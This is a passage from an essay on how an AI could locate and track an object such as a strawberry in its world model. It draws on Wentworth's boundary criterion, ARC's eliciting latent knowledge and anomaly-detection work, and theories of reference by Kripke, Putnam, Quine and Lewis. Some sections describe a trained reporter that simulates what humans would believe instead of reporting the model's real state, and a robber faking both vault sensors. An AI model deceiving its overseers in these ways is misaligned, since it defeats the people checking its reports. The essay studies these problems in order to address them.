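| The molecules inside the boundary at the start | Most of them leave and others take their place |
| Whatever is inside the original region | The flower can move |
| Whatever looks like the original contents | The flower blooms and wilts, and other flowers look similar |
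| An instance of a recurring pattern | There may be no other flowers |
| A dense region connected to the original one through space and time | Someone can dunk the flower in a bucket of water |
| The contents of cells with matching DNA, and anything within a few microns | A laboratory can expand the flower for microscopy, which bursts its cells, and it is still the same flower |

The DNA criterion also fails for clones, such as the berries from a single genet of strawberry plants.

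Wentworth's own proposal divides the variables of the simulation into three groups. *X* contains those inside a boundary, *Y* contains those far away, and *Z* contains the noisy ones in between, such as the positions of air molecules. The noise wipes out most of the information about *X* before it reaches *Y*. What gets through is a summary, *f*(*X*), which satisfies

*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

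so that anyone who knows the summary can predict the distant variables as well as someone who knows every detail of *X*. For a flower, the summary includes its shape and color, which affect air currents, insects and the eyes of anyone looking at it. (Wentworth's later work on natural latents also relies on summaries of this kind.)

The boundary extends through time as well as space, so it encloses a four-dimensional region, like one of Sider's worms. Wentworth compares possible boundaries by the amount of information in the smallest adequate summary for each. He identifies the flower with a boundary that agrees with the user's at the start and is a *local minimum*, meaning that any slight change to it would increase the amount of information needed. The minimum has to be local because a boundary around the entire garden would leave nothing far away to predict, so its summary could be empty.

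### Why losing the object is expensive

Suppose a boundary is drawn around a strawberry at noon and stays in place when someone carries the strawberry across the kitchen. At one o'clock, the strawberry is outside the boundary and counts as far away. But its cells have kept nearly the same positions relative to one another, so their arrangement inside the boundary at noon predicts their arrangement outside it at one o'clock, and the summary has to include all that detail. If the boundary had moved with the strawberry, very little of the detail would have reached anything outside it.

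Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 10⁵ bits to describe everything about the strawberry that affects distant things, and 10⁹ bits to describe the lasting arrangement of its cells. The boundary that follows the strawberry then requires about 10⁵ bits, and the one that stays behind requires about 10⁹. This reasoning only requires a model in which the strawberry has some fine structure that mostly lasts, not knowledge of the arrangement itself.

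The infridge, which ceases to exist when the strawberry leaves the refrigerator, fails the test for the same reason. Once the strawberry is on the table, the structure that was inside the infridge's boundary is outside it, and the summary becomes very large. This improves on plenitude and conventionalism, which gave no reason in the fruit itself to prefer the strawberry to the infridge. The criterion also helps distinguish the strawberry from its tissue. Puréeing destroys most of the arrangement of the cells, so little is gained by continuing the boundary around the purée. An AI that followed the boundary this criterion selects would not regard the purée as a safely preserved strawberry.

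### Difficulties with the boundary

The criterion depends on uncertainty, because a variable with a known value carries no information. If an AI knew the position of every molecule in a deterministic world, no summary would carry any information. Wentworth thinks that even such an AI should be able to use the concept of a flower, and suggests replacing probability with causation. The summary would then have to predict what happens to distant variables when someone intervenes on the flower or its surroundings. Wentworth suggests that tiny interventions would still have chaotic effects that look like noise, but calls this answer hand-wavy. The difficulty also matters in practice, because it gets worse as an AI learns more about the fruit.

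A boundary could also shrink the summary artificially by following every individual particle that interacts with the flower, because those particles carry the information away. Wentworth's remedy is to penalize boundaries for their complexity. This brings back Petersen's problem, because complexity depends on the language used to describe the boundary, but a boundary that tracks countless separate particles would be complex in any ordinary language.

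A related worry is that microwaves could carry information about a flower's internal structure a long way. Wentworth would count them as part of *Z*, on the grounds that noise destroys this information once they hit something, unless someone has set up an instrument to detect it. But an AI that wants to copy a strawberry will set up such an instrument.

Readers of the post asked how to tell which object the user means. A petal keeps its own fine structure, so a boundary around one petal should be a local minimum too. Wentworth accepts this, and relies on the initial boundary to distinguish the flower from the petal. That boundary can be rough, because the program can move it to the nearest local minimum.

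The north half of a flower is a worse candidate for an object, because a cut through the middle leaves closely related structure on both sides, and shifting the cut can improve the boundary. A cubic meter of air is worse still, because there is no natural answer to whether, five minutes later, it is the same region, the same molecules, or a region that has drifted with the wind. People can still refer to such things, usually by relating them to something that lasts. Wentworth allows that a culture might have a word for the north halves of flowers if, for instance, they got more sun and this mattered for something else. People's interests therefore affect which distant variables they choose, but not which boundaries are good for predicting those variables.

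One reader's example, the whole flower except for a single cell, seems more damaging. Wentworth grants that this is a well-defined object that one could follow over time. But if leaving out any cell yields another local minimum, leaving out any combination of cells might too, and a flower with *n* cells would again have up to 2ⁿ candidates. One could reply that the missing cell's structure is related to that of its neighbors, so putting it back would lower the quantity being minimized. Whether the incomplete flower is a local minimum then depends on whether adding a whole cell counts as a slight change, which the proposal does not specify.

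### Attempts on simulated systems

Wentworth did not run the criterion on a simulated flower, which would take an enormous amount of computation, and suggested testing it on a wave instead. A wave moves and changes shape while different particles take part in it. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, ran a related method on several small systems. Their algorithm observes microscopic elements and labels each one as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. It looks for boundaries *b* that satisfy

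*p*(*s*, *z* | *b*) = *p*(*s* | *b*) *p*(*z* | *b*)

where *z* is the inside and *s* the environment. Once the boundary's behavior is known, the inside provides no further information about the environment. Statisticians call such a boundary a *Markov blanket*. The labels can change over time, so an object can travel or exchange matter with its surroundings.

In simple numerical experiments, the algorithm correctly labeled the components of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor (a standard chaotic system), and a simulated cell. The fuse is the most relevant example because the burning region consumes different material as it moves. These results show that software can find some objects of this sort without a user drawing the boundary. They don't confirm Wentworth's criterion, which tracks an object by its internal structure, because Beck and Ramstead classify objects only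 by how their boundaries behave. Two objects with entirely different insides can therefore belong to the same type.

### The pattern view applied to the five cases

Ripening is again the easiest case. The berry's cells mostly keep their neighbors, so the boundary that is simplest to describe stays around the berry all week. Unlike Wiggins's theory, this explanation doesn't require anyone to know what kind of thing the berry is.

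The cap is like a petal. The flesh with the cap and the flesh without it are probably both local minima. A user can choose between them by drawing the boundary carefully, but a careless boundary may produce either.

The fuzzy surface matters less here than it did for the universalist. A water molecule that is working loose from the skin carries almost no lasting information about the berry, so including it or leaving it out barely changes how good the boundary is. The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ collections become tiny variations on a single good boundary. One of them might be slightly better than the rest, but which one would depend on details of the model unrelated to strawberries. For Ladyman, looking for an exact edge would mistake the scale at which strawberries exist, like trying to locate the edge of a tectonic plate to within a millimeter.

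The rebuilt strawberry is a harder case. In reply to a comment about the ship of Theseus, Wentworth says that if someone reconstructs a ship perfectly, down to the molecules, all the information carries over and it is unambiguously the same ship. By the same reasoning, the rebuilt strawberry is Ruby. If the boundary ended at the crushing, the rebuilt berry would count as far away, and the summary would have to include Ruby's entire structure.

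But the structure had to be somewhere in the meantime. In practice, nobody could work out from the pulp where each molecule used to be, so the machine must have kept a record. If the criterion applies to preserved structure wherever it is stored, then Ruby was partly or wholly a computer file for an hour. The alternative is to treat the record as part of *Z*, like the microwaves, and accept that Ruby's boundary has a gap. That is closer to what people would say, but it is the user's choice and doesn't follow from the criterion.

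The replica is a harder case, because the argument about the ship didn't depend on which matter the ship was made of. If a machine scans Ruby, destroys it and builds a replica from other atoms, the replica has all of Ruby's structure and should count as Ruby. But if Ruby survives and lies next to the replica, a boundary that leaves the replica out is heavily penalized, since Ruby's structure before the scan predicts the position of every cell in the replica. The best-scoring boundary may well enclose both. Switching to causation doesn't help, because bruising Ruby before the scan would also have bruised the replica.

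Wentworth answers similar puzzles, such as a bacterium that divides, by saying that there are several local minima and that the choice among them depends on which variables one counts as far away. That would allow us to pick out Ruby alone, the replica alone or the pair. But how we judge the replica would then depend on whether the original survived, which conflicts with Wiggins's principle that whether *a* is *b* depends only on *a* and *b*.

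The same problem arises in Yudkowsky's task. If two strawberries match cell for cell, the structure of one predicts the structure of the other almost perfectly, so a criterion based on cellular structure has trouble treating them as two objects. An AI that already knew their common design could account for it, which would remove the correlation. But the AI could then no longer use the arrangement of cells to track either strawberry, and would have to rely on the differences between their molecules.

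### What the person pointing has to supply

In ordinary cases, the boundary criterion does much to make the linking problem well-posed. It reduces an astronomical number of candidates to a few worth tracking, such as the strawberry, its flesh and its individual cells, provided that some rule about step size excludes the berry with one cell missing. It is also fairly stable, because slightly different initial boundaries usually lead to the same local minimum. Wentworth adds that the approach still works if the simulation changes from classical to quantum physics. AIXI-atomic's goal could not carry over in this way, because it referred to a particular sort of atom rather than to structure that both theories can describe.

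The person pointing still has to select one of the remaining candidates. A boundary drawn around the whole fruit can do this, but a word or a photograph may not. The criterion also doesn't distinguish between kinds of object, so it would track a wax strawberry as well as a real one. And it can only be applied if someone can draw the first boundary in the AI's model. In a simulated garden, they can do this by circling a flower on a screen, but if the model consists of several thousand unlabeled numbers, they would first have to find out which ones relate to the strawberry.

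## Objects picked out by what normally causes our observations

An engineer who can't interpret an AI's internal numbers may still know what its cameras have recorded. If the AI's model predicts that a camera will show a red, cone-shaped thing on a plate, some part of the model is responsible for that prediction, and the engineer could look there for the model's representation of the strawberry. Philosophers of language have also traced effects back to causes to explain how people can refer to things they know little about.

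### The source of a word

Until the 1970s, most philosophers thought that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke objected that speakers are often ignorant or wrong. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If Gödel had stolen the proof from an unknown man named Schmidt, those people would be wrong about Gödel, but they would still be talking about him and not about Schmidt. Kripke proposed that someone first gives a thing its name, usually in its presence, and that later speakers learn the name from earlier ones. According to *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023), he held that this causal-historical chain fixes what the name refers to, and he extended the view to terms for natural kinds.

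Hilary Putnam made a similar proposal about words such as "water". He imagined a distant planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that even long before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth meant H₂O by "water" and people on the other planet meant the other liquid, because those were the liquids they had encountered. By the same reasoning, someone who has only eaten real strawberries does not mean wax ones by "strawberry", even if a good wax one would fool them.

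A name's referent can change as the name passes from speaker to speaker. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo misunderstood a report and applied it to the island. Gareth Evans used this example to argue that a name refers to the *dominant* source of the information people associate with it, which is now the island. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, emphasizes that speakers usually ground a name in its bearer many times, through perceptual encounters after the first naming. On either account, a few wax berries among a million training photographs would not change what "strawberry" refers to.

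Defining an object by what normally causes our observations of it could also help when an AI's model changes. AIXI-atomic, the diamond-making agent that could believe only in classical atoms, ended up caring about an imaginary universe outside a giant computer. If its makers had defined diamond as whatever normally causes diamond images on the webcam, the agent would have looked for diamond inside the imagined computer, where simulated nuclei and electrons produce those images. Since the simulation matches real physics, its goal would have stayed connected to real diamonds.

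Kripke made a separate claim about what things are, called the *essentiality of origin*. A table made from one block of wood could not have been made from a different block, although a similar table could have been. His argument also applies to Ruby, the berry from the earlier cases. Suppose Ruby grew from flower A. Any berry that could have grown from flower B could have done so while Ruby was growing from A. They would then have been two different berries, and two different things could not have been the same thing. So the berry from B would not have been Ruby, even if A had never flowered. Nathan Salmon pointed out that the argument also assumes, roughly, that growing from B in a certain way is enough to make something that particular berry. This assumption is already a substantial claim about origins, and it does not follow from a theory of how names refer.

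If Kripke is right, an atom-for-atom replica of Ruby isn't Ruby and couldn't have been. It is less clear whether the rebuilt berry is Ruby. Its matter came from Ruby's flower, but someone could regard the reassembly as a second origin.

### Why correct answers are not enough

ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge describes several ways an AI's ontology could differ from ours. People might think in terms of solid bodies and fluids while the AI represents the world as atoms. Or the AI might predict events using abstractions that people lack, such as principles about how ideas spread that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. ARC worries most about a messier mismatch, in which the AI's internal quantities are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts and may not look like abstractions at all.

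Suppose engineers train an extra component, a *reporter*, to read the model's internal state and report whether there is a strawberry on the plate. They want a *direct translator*, which computes the answer from the model's own variables. If the model has a variable for what occupies each position in the kitchen, the reporter could check the positions on the plate. Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which computes what a person would conclude from the predicted video. If people label every training example correctly, both reporters get every one right, and their answers differ only when something fools the camera.

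ARC considered penalizing complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the size of that model doesn't depend on the AI, whereas translation can become more complicated as the AI's model grows. Beyond some point, the penalty would favor the human simulator.

### Two sensors and a glider

*Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), written for the Alignment Research Center by its founder, Paul Christiano, describes another approach. The approach is to start from a pattern in the observations and look inside the model for the reason the pattern occurs. Its example is the glider that Dennett discussed, which moves 25 cells diagonally in 100 steps.

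In Christiano's example, scientists observe a Game of Life grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is on, which happens on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps. This actually happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that an object travels from A to B and call it a "glider", without knowing that it has five cells or even what rules the grid follows.

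They then train a model to predict the sensor readings. Suppose the model works by turning on a random 10% of the cells in a large grid, simulating 1,000 steps and reporting what each sensor would record. The scientists search for a *heuristic argument*, a chain of estimates that explains the model's output without proving anything. The simplest one treats the cells as independent of one another. It gives estimates of 5% of cells on after one step and about 0.75% after two. But it implies that the sensors are independent too, so it doesn't explain the correlation.

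A better argument adds a specific series of events. The five cells of a glider appear by chance in the initial grid, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. Nothing gets in the glider's way, so the rules carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B. This argument predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is less than half the true rate but forty times the rate predicted by assuming independence.

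When the pattern occurs in a new case, the scientists check whether the events in the argument took place: a glider appeared and nothing got in its way. The same explanation covers the new case if they did, but not if one glider passed through A and a different one through B. In a reply to a reader, Christiano (2022) says that the scientists would not need to follow the argument themselves, as long as their method examines the model's internals and applies the argument. This matters because people may be unable to follow such an argument in a model with trillions of parameters.

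### Setting aside rare causes

In Christiano's example, gliders make the sensors fire in sequence on 0.004% of steps, and coincidence does so on 0.0001%. On another 0.000001%, a small pattern called an acorn appears between the sensors and expands until it sets off both. A complete explanation of the firing sequence would include all three causes, so coincidences and acorns would also pass the test for gliders.

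The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a cautious remedy. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of reason *i*, and suppose no two reasons operate at once. A set *S* of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly all the training cases:

Σ_{i in S} *p*ᵢ ≥ (1 − ε) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ

The test flags a new case as suspicious if any plausibly good set leaves out the reason behind it. A case due to reason *j* is therefore flagged exactly when *p*ⱼ ≤ ε Σᵢ *p*ᵢ. With ε at 0.1%, acorns are flagged, because they account for about 0.02% of the total. Coincidences account for over 2%, so they are not flagged. This is why Christiano asks for an explanation of the *correlation* between the sensors and not just of how often the pattern occurs. Coincidences contribute nothing to the correlation, so an explanation of it can leave them out.

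The remedy's results depend on how finely one divides the reasons. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects looking the same over time and ε is one in a billion, the test flags all of them.

Artificial divisions can do more damage. Suppose every training photograph shows a strawberry in a refrigerator, and a new one shows it on a table. Someone could split "strawberries keep their appearance from minute to minute" into a part about refrigerators and a part about everywhere else. The first part covers all the training data but not the new photograph, so the infridge is again a candidate. Christiano hopes to rule out such divisions by looking at what the explanation relies on. A berry's cells hold together for a minute in the same way on a table as in a refrigerator, so the explanation should still apply on the table. If this can be made precise, it rules out the infridge, as Wentworth's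 boundary does.

### The latest common cause

A *glider gun* is a pattern that emits one glider after another. If one forms on the grid, its gliders will set off both sensors in the usual way. But in the argument from the training data, gliders appear by chance in the initial grid, whereas these come from the gun. The test would flag them, although the scientists wanted to detect gliders, not anything unusual.

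Christiano suggests using both sensors to locate the glider more precisely, as the *latest* common cause of their firing. The gun is an earlier common cause. To implement this, ARC would consider only explanations that account for the correlation in the training data, A's firing in the new case, and B's firing in the new case. It would flag the new case only if one of these explanations failed to cover the two firings *together*. With the gun, any explanation of B's firing has to include a glider that passed through A and met no obstacle. Any explanation of the training correlation has to include the fact that such gliders set off both sensors. An explanation that includes both already covers the two firings together.

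The same method could protect a diamond in a vault, watched by a camera and resting on a pressure plate. If an AI foils a robbery in an unprecedented way, the diamond is still there and still causes both sensors to give normal readings. If a robber fakes both readings, an explanation can account for each separately and leave out the robber's role in making them agree, because that role doesn't help explain the training data. With only one sensor, the method could not distinguish these cases. Christiano is unsure the idea will work, partly because it isn't obvious what a correlation between two sensors means in a single case.

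### What counts as a strawberry

Christiano applies the method to strawberries by starting from observations that tend to occur together, such as the shape, the red color, the green stem, the seeds and the flavor. There is a strawberry on the plate if these observations occur and every argument that explains 99.9999% of their correlation in the training data also covers this case. His verdicts are stricter than most people's:

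| Case | A strawberry? | Christiano's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory makes an imitation with the right look and flavor | No | The physical properties of strawberries do not cause the observations |
| A machine makes an atomic replica | No | The properties are right, but they occur together because of the machine |
| Scientists sequence a strawberry's genome, synthesize it and grow a plant that bears fruit | No | The usual biology produces the fruit, but the genes occur together because of the synthesis |
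| A robot picks a strawberry in a field | Yes | The properties have their usual source and persist in the usual way |
| A robot picks a strawberry, smashes it and carefully reconstructs it | No | Reconstruction preserved the properties, not ordinary persistence |

Some of these verdicts are conditional. The imitation is ruled out only if the observations are demanding enough that very few fakes in the training data pass. If no robot has ever picked fruit before, accepting the robot's strawberry depends on the unproven idea of a latest common cause. The reconstructed strawberry should ideally count if and only if the smashed one would have, which Christiano says is "up to us".

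He first thought that rejecting the atomic replica was a bug, but later came to see it as exactly right. If he asked an AI to move him from one place to another, he would not want it to kill him and create a perfect copy at the destination. This comparison seems to support less than he concludes from it, because someone who asks to be moved wants one particular person to arrive, whereas "put a strawberry on the plate" is a request for any strawberry. A diner could accept the replica as a strawberry and still deny that it is Ruby. ARC's diamond is a better parallel. A diamond normally stays the same because its atoms return to their places after small disturbances. If a robber swaps it for a perfect replica, the camera still shows a diamond, but for a different reason, and the owner has lost the original.

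The method can accept gliders from a gun and reject strawberry replicas from a machine without contradiction, because the observations have different kinds of common cause. A and B both respond to one moving glider. But a strawberry's color and seeds are separate properties, and neither causes the other, so the latest common cause of observing both may be its genes or the history of the species. If a model treats the strawberry as a single unit, the common cause could be the fruit itself, and the replica might then pass. The verdict therefore depends partly on the AI's ontology, which is awkward for a method meant to work across ontologies.

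### Made to order

By Christiano's test, neither an assembled fruit nor fruit from a synthesized genome is a strawberry. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's request for two strawberries that match cell for cell, since an AI would presumably have to manufacture at least one of them. If "strawberry" means whatever has the normal cause, the AI could do everything Yudkowsky wanted to test without producing a strawberry.

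Christiano mentions the duplicates only in passing, saying that defining "identical down to the cellular level" with ARC's approach would be "more complicated and we think less interesting, though still possible". He thinks it is more important to get one real strawberry onto a plate. The method should work even if an AI has to run a military campaign to protect a convoy carrying the last surviving strawberry, and even if an equally complicated plan could swap in a fake that nobody would detect.

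This reply concerns "identical", but the conflict arises over "strawberry". One could avoid the conflict by asking for two objects whose cells match those of a normally grown strawberry, whatever the objects' origin. The AI would then need to link "cell" and "match" to its model, perhaps through microscope images. But manufactured cells may not be what normally causes our observations of cells either, so the same difficulty could arise over "cell".

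### The fruit, its skin or its species

A theory that picks out an object by its effects must specify which of their causes is the object. Seeing a strawberry depends on a patch of red skin, the fruit, the plant that bore it and the species that produced the plant. Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the *qua problem* ("qua" is Latin for "as") and made it the best-known objection to purely causal theories. When someone points at a strawberry and introduces the word "strawberry", a causal theory must explain why the word applies to the thing as a strawberry, and not as a fruit or a red object. W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a foreign word used near rabbits raises a related difficulty. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, describes the version for individuals. Someone who names a newborn kitten Felix could be naming a momentary stage of the cat, the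 cat without its hair, or a four-dimensional object that extends through the cat's whole life.

Devitt and Sterelny concluded that the speaker must also have a description in mind, such as "this species of animal". Such *hybrid* theories rely less on causation, but they reintroduce the risk that the description is wrong. They must also explain how "animal" got its meaning.

Max Deutsch tries to do without the description by pointing out that causes act through some of their properties and not others. If hot acid cracks a glass beaker, the heat is responsible and the acidity is not. Similarly, an elephant might cause someone to coin the word "elephant" because it is an elephant and not because it is loud. Papic replies that causal relevance does not single out one property. On the usual test, a property is relevant if the effect would not have occurred without it. The heat meets this test,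 but so does the thickness of the glass. When someone names elephants, the animal's size, its nearness, the namer's eyesight and the namer's intentions all meet it too. A beaker can break for several reasons at once, but a theory of meaning has to settle on one meaning for the word.

Triangulation between sensors partly answers Papic's objection, because it considers where the causal paths to the sensors split as well as which causes are relevant. If a camera photographs a piece of fruit and a kitchen scale shows that it weighs twenty grams, the skin could explain the image but not the weight. The plant and the species influenced both readings, but only by producing the fruit. The fruit is therefore a much better candidate for the latest common cause of the two readings.

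Different sensors would pick out a different object, however. Two cameras pointed at the same side of the berry might converge on its skin, and cameras pointed at two berries from one plant could converge on the plant. So the choice of sensors helps determine which object is picked out, as the description does in a hybrid theory. The engineer doesn't have to describe strawberries correctly, which is an advantage, but a person still has to choose the sensors. And while the berry is intact, no choice of sensors can separate it from its tissue or its present stage. To do that, an engineer would have to include observations over time and decide whether what they want to track survives the changes those observations show.

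### The normal cause and the five cases

The pattern view tracks a berry by its structure, and the sortal view by the activity characteristic of its kind. The normal-cause view asks why the observations occur, which often sides with the sortal view:

| Case | Sortal view | Pattern view | Normal-cause view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | At most a part the berry can lose | Depends on the first boundary | Depends on the chosen observations |
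| Ripening | Same strawberry | Same strawberry | Same strawberry |
| Rebuild | At best a new strawberry | The original, if stored structure counts | Not a strawberry, unless we count the pulp |
| Replica | Not the original, but perhaps a strawberry | Could be the original if that no longer exists | Neither the original nor a strawberry |
| Fuzzy surface | One strawberry without an exact edge | One good boundary with tiny variations | One cause without an exact edge |

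Ripening is easy to handle if the training data include berries that ripen, because the explanation then covers gradual change. Christiano lists the green stem among his observations, so the stem should count as part of what causes them, but a cook could leave it off the list. At the fuzzy surface, adding or removing a loose molecule makes no detectable difference to any sensor, so all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ collections of molecules explain the readings equally well.

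The views differ most clearly on the rebuilt strawberry. Its structure carries over, which can be enough for Wentworth's boundary, but it fails Christiano's test because the structure carries over for an unusual reason. He similarly says that if a glider hits debris, starts to fall apart and recovers only because it hits a second piece, this would probably not count as one glider's journey, unless such recoveries were common enough in the training data. By the same standard, if machines routinely rebuilt crushed fruit, rebuilt berries could count as strawberries. Wiggins could not accept that, because he holds that the nature of a kind determines what its members survive, regardless of how often something happens.

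### How far the programme has come

When ARC published these ideas in 2022, it was dividing its research about equally between defining explanations, finding them, and using them to detect unusual causes. It also proposed experiments on small systems. In one, a model predicts the readings of two sensors on a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid, and researchers try to distinguish a single glider from two gliders whose timing happens to match.

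By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had shifted its emphasis away from detecting unusual causes. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers calls this an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the hope behind it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. The researcher also reports that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure in a model and use it to improve an estimate.

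The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its current work as trying to outperform random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. Sampling means running a network on many inputs and averaging the results. It reveals little about rare failures and doesn't explain why an output occurs. ARC wants to calculate the average from the network's weights instead.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simple type of network with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It tracks means, covariances and, when more precision is needed, higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across computing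 budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. The paper also proves that the method needs about *n* times less computation than sampling for networks of fixed depth and width *n* with polynomial activation functions, provided the target error is small enough.

The result matters for identifying strawberries because following cumulants through a network in this way is the only form of heuristic argument for which Christiano thought the glider test could be made precise. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it represents no objects such as gliders or strawberries. For trained networks, ARC hopes to record each piece of structure as it forms during training, because someone could in principle scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could recover its structure from the weights.

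## Whether anything settles which candidate a word refers to

Each of the views so far leaves several candidates for "the strawberry". Wentworth's boundary criterion needs someone to draw the first boundary, and no choice of sensors can distinguish an intact berry from its present stage. W. V. O. Quine argued that no further fact about how people use the word settles which candidate it refers to.

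### Three translations of one word

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when various animals are in view. The speaker says yes to rabbits and no to owls. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, every situation that contains a rabbit also contains an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on its rabbit, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of the animal's life, so the speaker's answers fit all three translations.

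The linguist could point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to favor translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part". But to ask the question, the linguist has to translate "the same", and the native phrase might mean "part of the same animal as", in which case yes would also be the right answer if "gavagai" referred to parts. The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman* gives a similar example for stages, in which one linguist translates a question as "Is this the same rabbit as that?" and another can translate it as "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?"

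The argument works just as well on English. Suppose the linguist speaks no English and studies someone in a kitchen:

| The English sentence | "Strawberry" means a whole berry | It means an attached part of a berry | It means a stage of a berry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a strawberry" | That is a berry | That is an attached berry part | That is a berry stage |
| "It's the same strawberry as yesterday" | It is yesterday's berry | It belongs to the same whole as yesterday's part | It belongs to the same series as yesterday's stage |
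| "There are two strawberries here" | Two berries are here | Parts of two wholes are here | Stages from two series are here |

The three translations of each sentence are true in the same situations, because the changes to "same" and "two" make up for the change to "strawberry". In this sense, the schemes hardly affect which sentences count as true, which is how *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) summarizes Quine's claim.

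Gareth Evans objected in the 1970s that such schemes become awkward once words combine. Many strawberries are white in the middle, but people call them red. If "strawberry" applies to attached parts, it applies to the white middle, so "red" has to mean something like "belonging to a thing with a red skin". A translator can make that change throughout, but the dictionary gets clumsier with every adjective. Quine agreed that a working linguist would choose "rabbit". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a passage from "Ontological Relativity" in which he attributes the choice to an implicit maxim that a short expression probably refers to something that lasts, is fairly uniform, and moves as a whole against its background. He considered this a practical rule for translators, not evidence about what speakers mean.

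Quine claimed that reference is indeterminate, not merely unknown to the linguist. He held that the only facts about meaning are facts about people's dispositions to respond to what they observe. If those dispositions fit three translations, no other fact can make one of them correct. Someone who thinks that other facts matter, such as facts about the speaker's brain, can accept the story about the linguist and reject Quine's conclusion.

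### Putnam's relabelling

Quine's candidates at least occupy roughly the same place as the strawberry. In Hilary Putnam's *permutation argument*, a word's referent can be something else entirely. Suppose the world contains only a strawberry, a lemon and a camera, which we call Ruby, Lem and Cam, and that only the strawberry is red. Now shift every referent one place along:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Relabelled interpretation |
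|---|---|---|
| "Ruby" | The strawberry | The lemon |
| "Lem" | The lemon | The camera |
| "Cam" | The camera | The strawberry |
| "is red" | Applies only to the strawberry | Applies only to the lemon |

"Ruby is red" is true on both interpretations. On the relabelled one, "Ruby" refers to the lemon, and "is red" applies to the lemon because the predicate no longer means *red*. Both interpretations also make "Lem is red" false and "exactly one thing is red" true.

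The trick is general. Let *I*(*n*) be the thing a name *n* refers to, *I*(*P*) the set of things a predicate *P* applies to, and π a relabelling that sends each thing to a different thing in the same world, never sending two things to one. Then

*I*(*n*) ∈ *I*(*P*) if and only if π(*I*(*n*)) ∈ {π(*x*) : *x* ∈ *I*(*P*)}

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" and "everything". If we also allow relabellings that leave some things where they are, a world of *n* things has *n*! of them, which is 6 for this one. Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates the argument with a similar small model, simplified from the appendix to Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History*. Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam’s Model-Theoretic Arguments*, defends this and two related arguments against most mathematical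 objections, so critics do better to attack the philosophical premises.

One reply, from the causal theory of reference, is that "Ruby" refers to the strawberry because the strawberry, and not the lemon, causes people to say "Ruby". Putnam answered that this is "just more theory", since any statement of the causal theory contains words such as "causes" and "refers", and we can relabel those too. For example, suppose we add the verb "affects", which applies to the pair (strawberry, camera) because the strawberry forms an image in the camera. The sentence "Ruby affects Cam" is then true. After the relabelling, "Ruby" refers to the lemon, "Cam" refers to the strawberry, and "affects" applies to the pair (lemon, strawberry), so the sentence is still true.

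Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that this misunderstands what a constraint on reference is. The causal theorist requires the referent to actually be the cause, and the lemon isn't. Making a sentence about causes come out true is not enough. Lewis concedes that someone who keeps demanding proof that each new answer has a determinate meaning will never lose the debate, but an account of reference can be correct without winning it. This seems right, and it is especially easy to see with a robot, whose gripper closes on the strawberry or on the lemon, whatever anyone takes the word "closes" to mean.

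### Lewis's natural candidates

Although Lewis defended the causal theorist's right to reply, he doubted that causation was the missing constraint. He thought causes usually matter because people have them in mind, as when someone thinks of a berry as the thing they are looking at. If so, causation's role depends on what people already think, so it cannot explain how their thoughts got determinate contents. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, published a year earlier, he looked for the constraint in the things referred to. He held that a word refers to the candidate that best combines fit with the way people use the word and *naturalness*, the mark of properties that make things really similar. Others later called this *reference magnetism*, because natural candidates seem to attract reference.

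Lewis compares a cat named Bruce with the cat-shaped volume of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is a far better candidate because the density and the chemical elements change abruptly at his edge, while little changes at the edge of the volume. Similarly, a strawberry is a better candidate than a strawberry-shaped portion of air and tablecloth a few centimeters to its left. Putnam's relabelled predicates also pick out poor candidates, since in a world with billions of things, an arbitrary relabelling would make "red" apply to a jumble with nothing in common.

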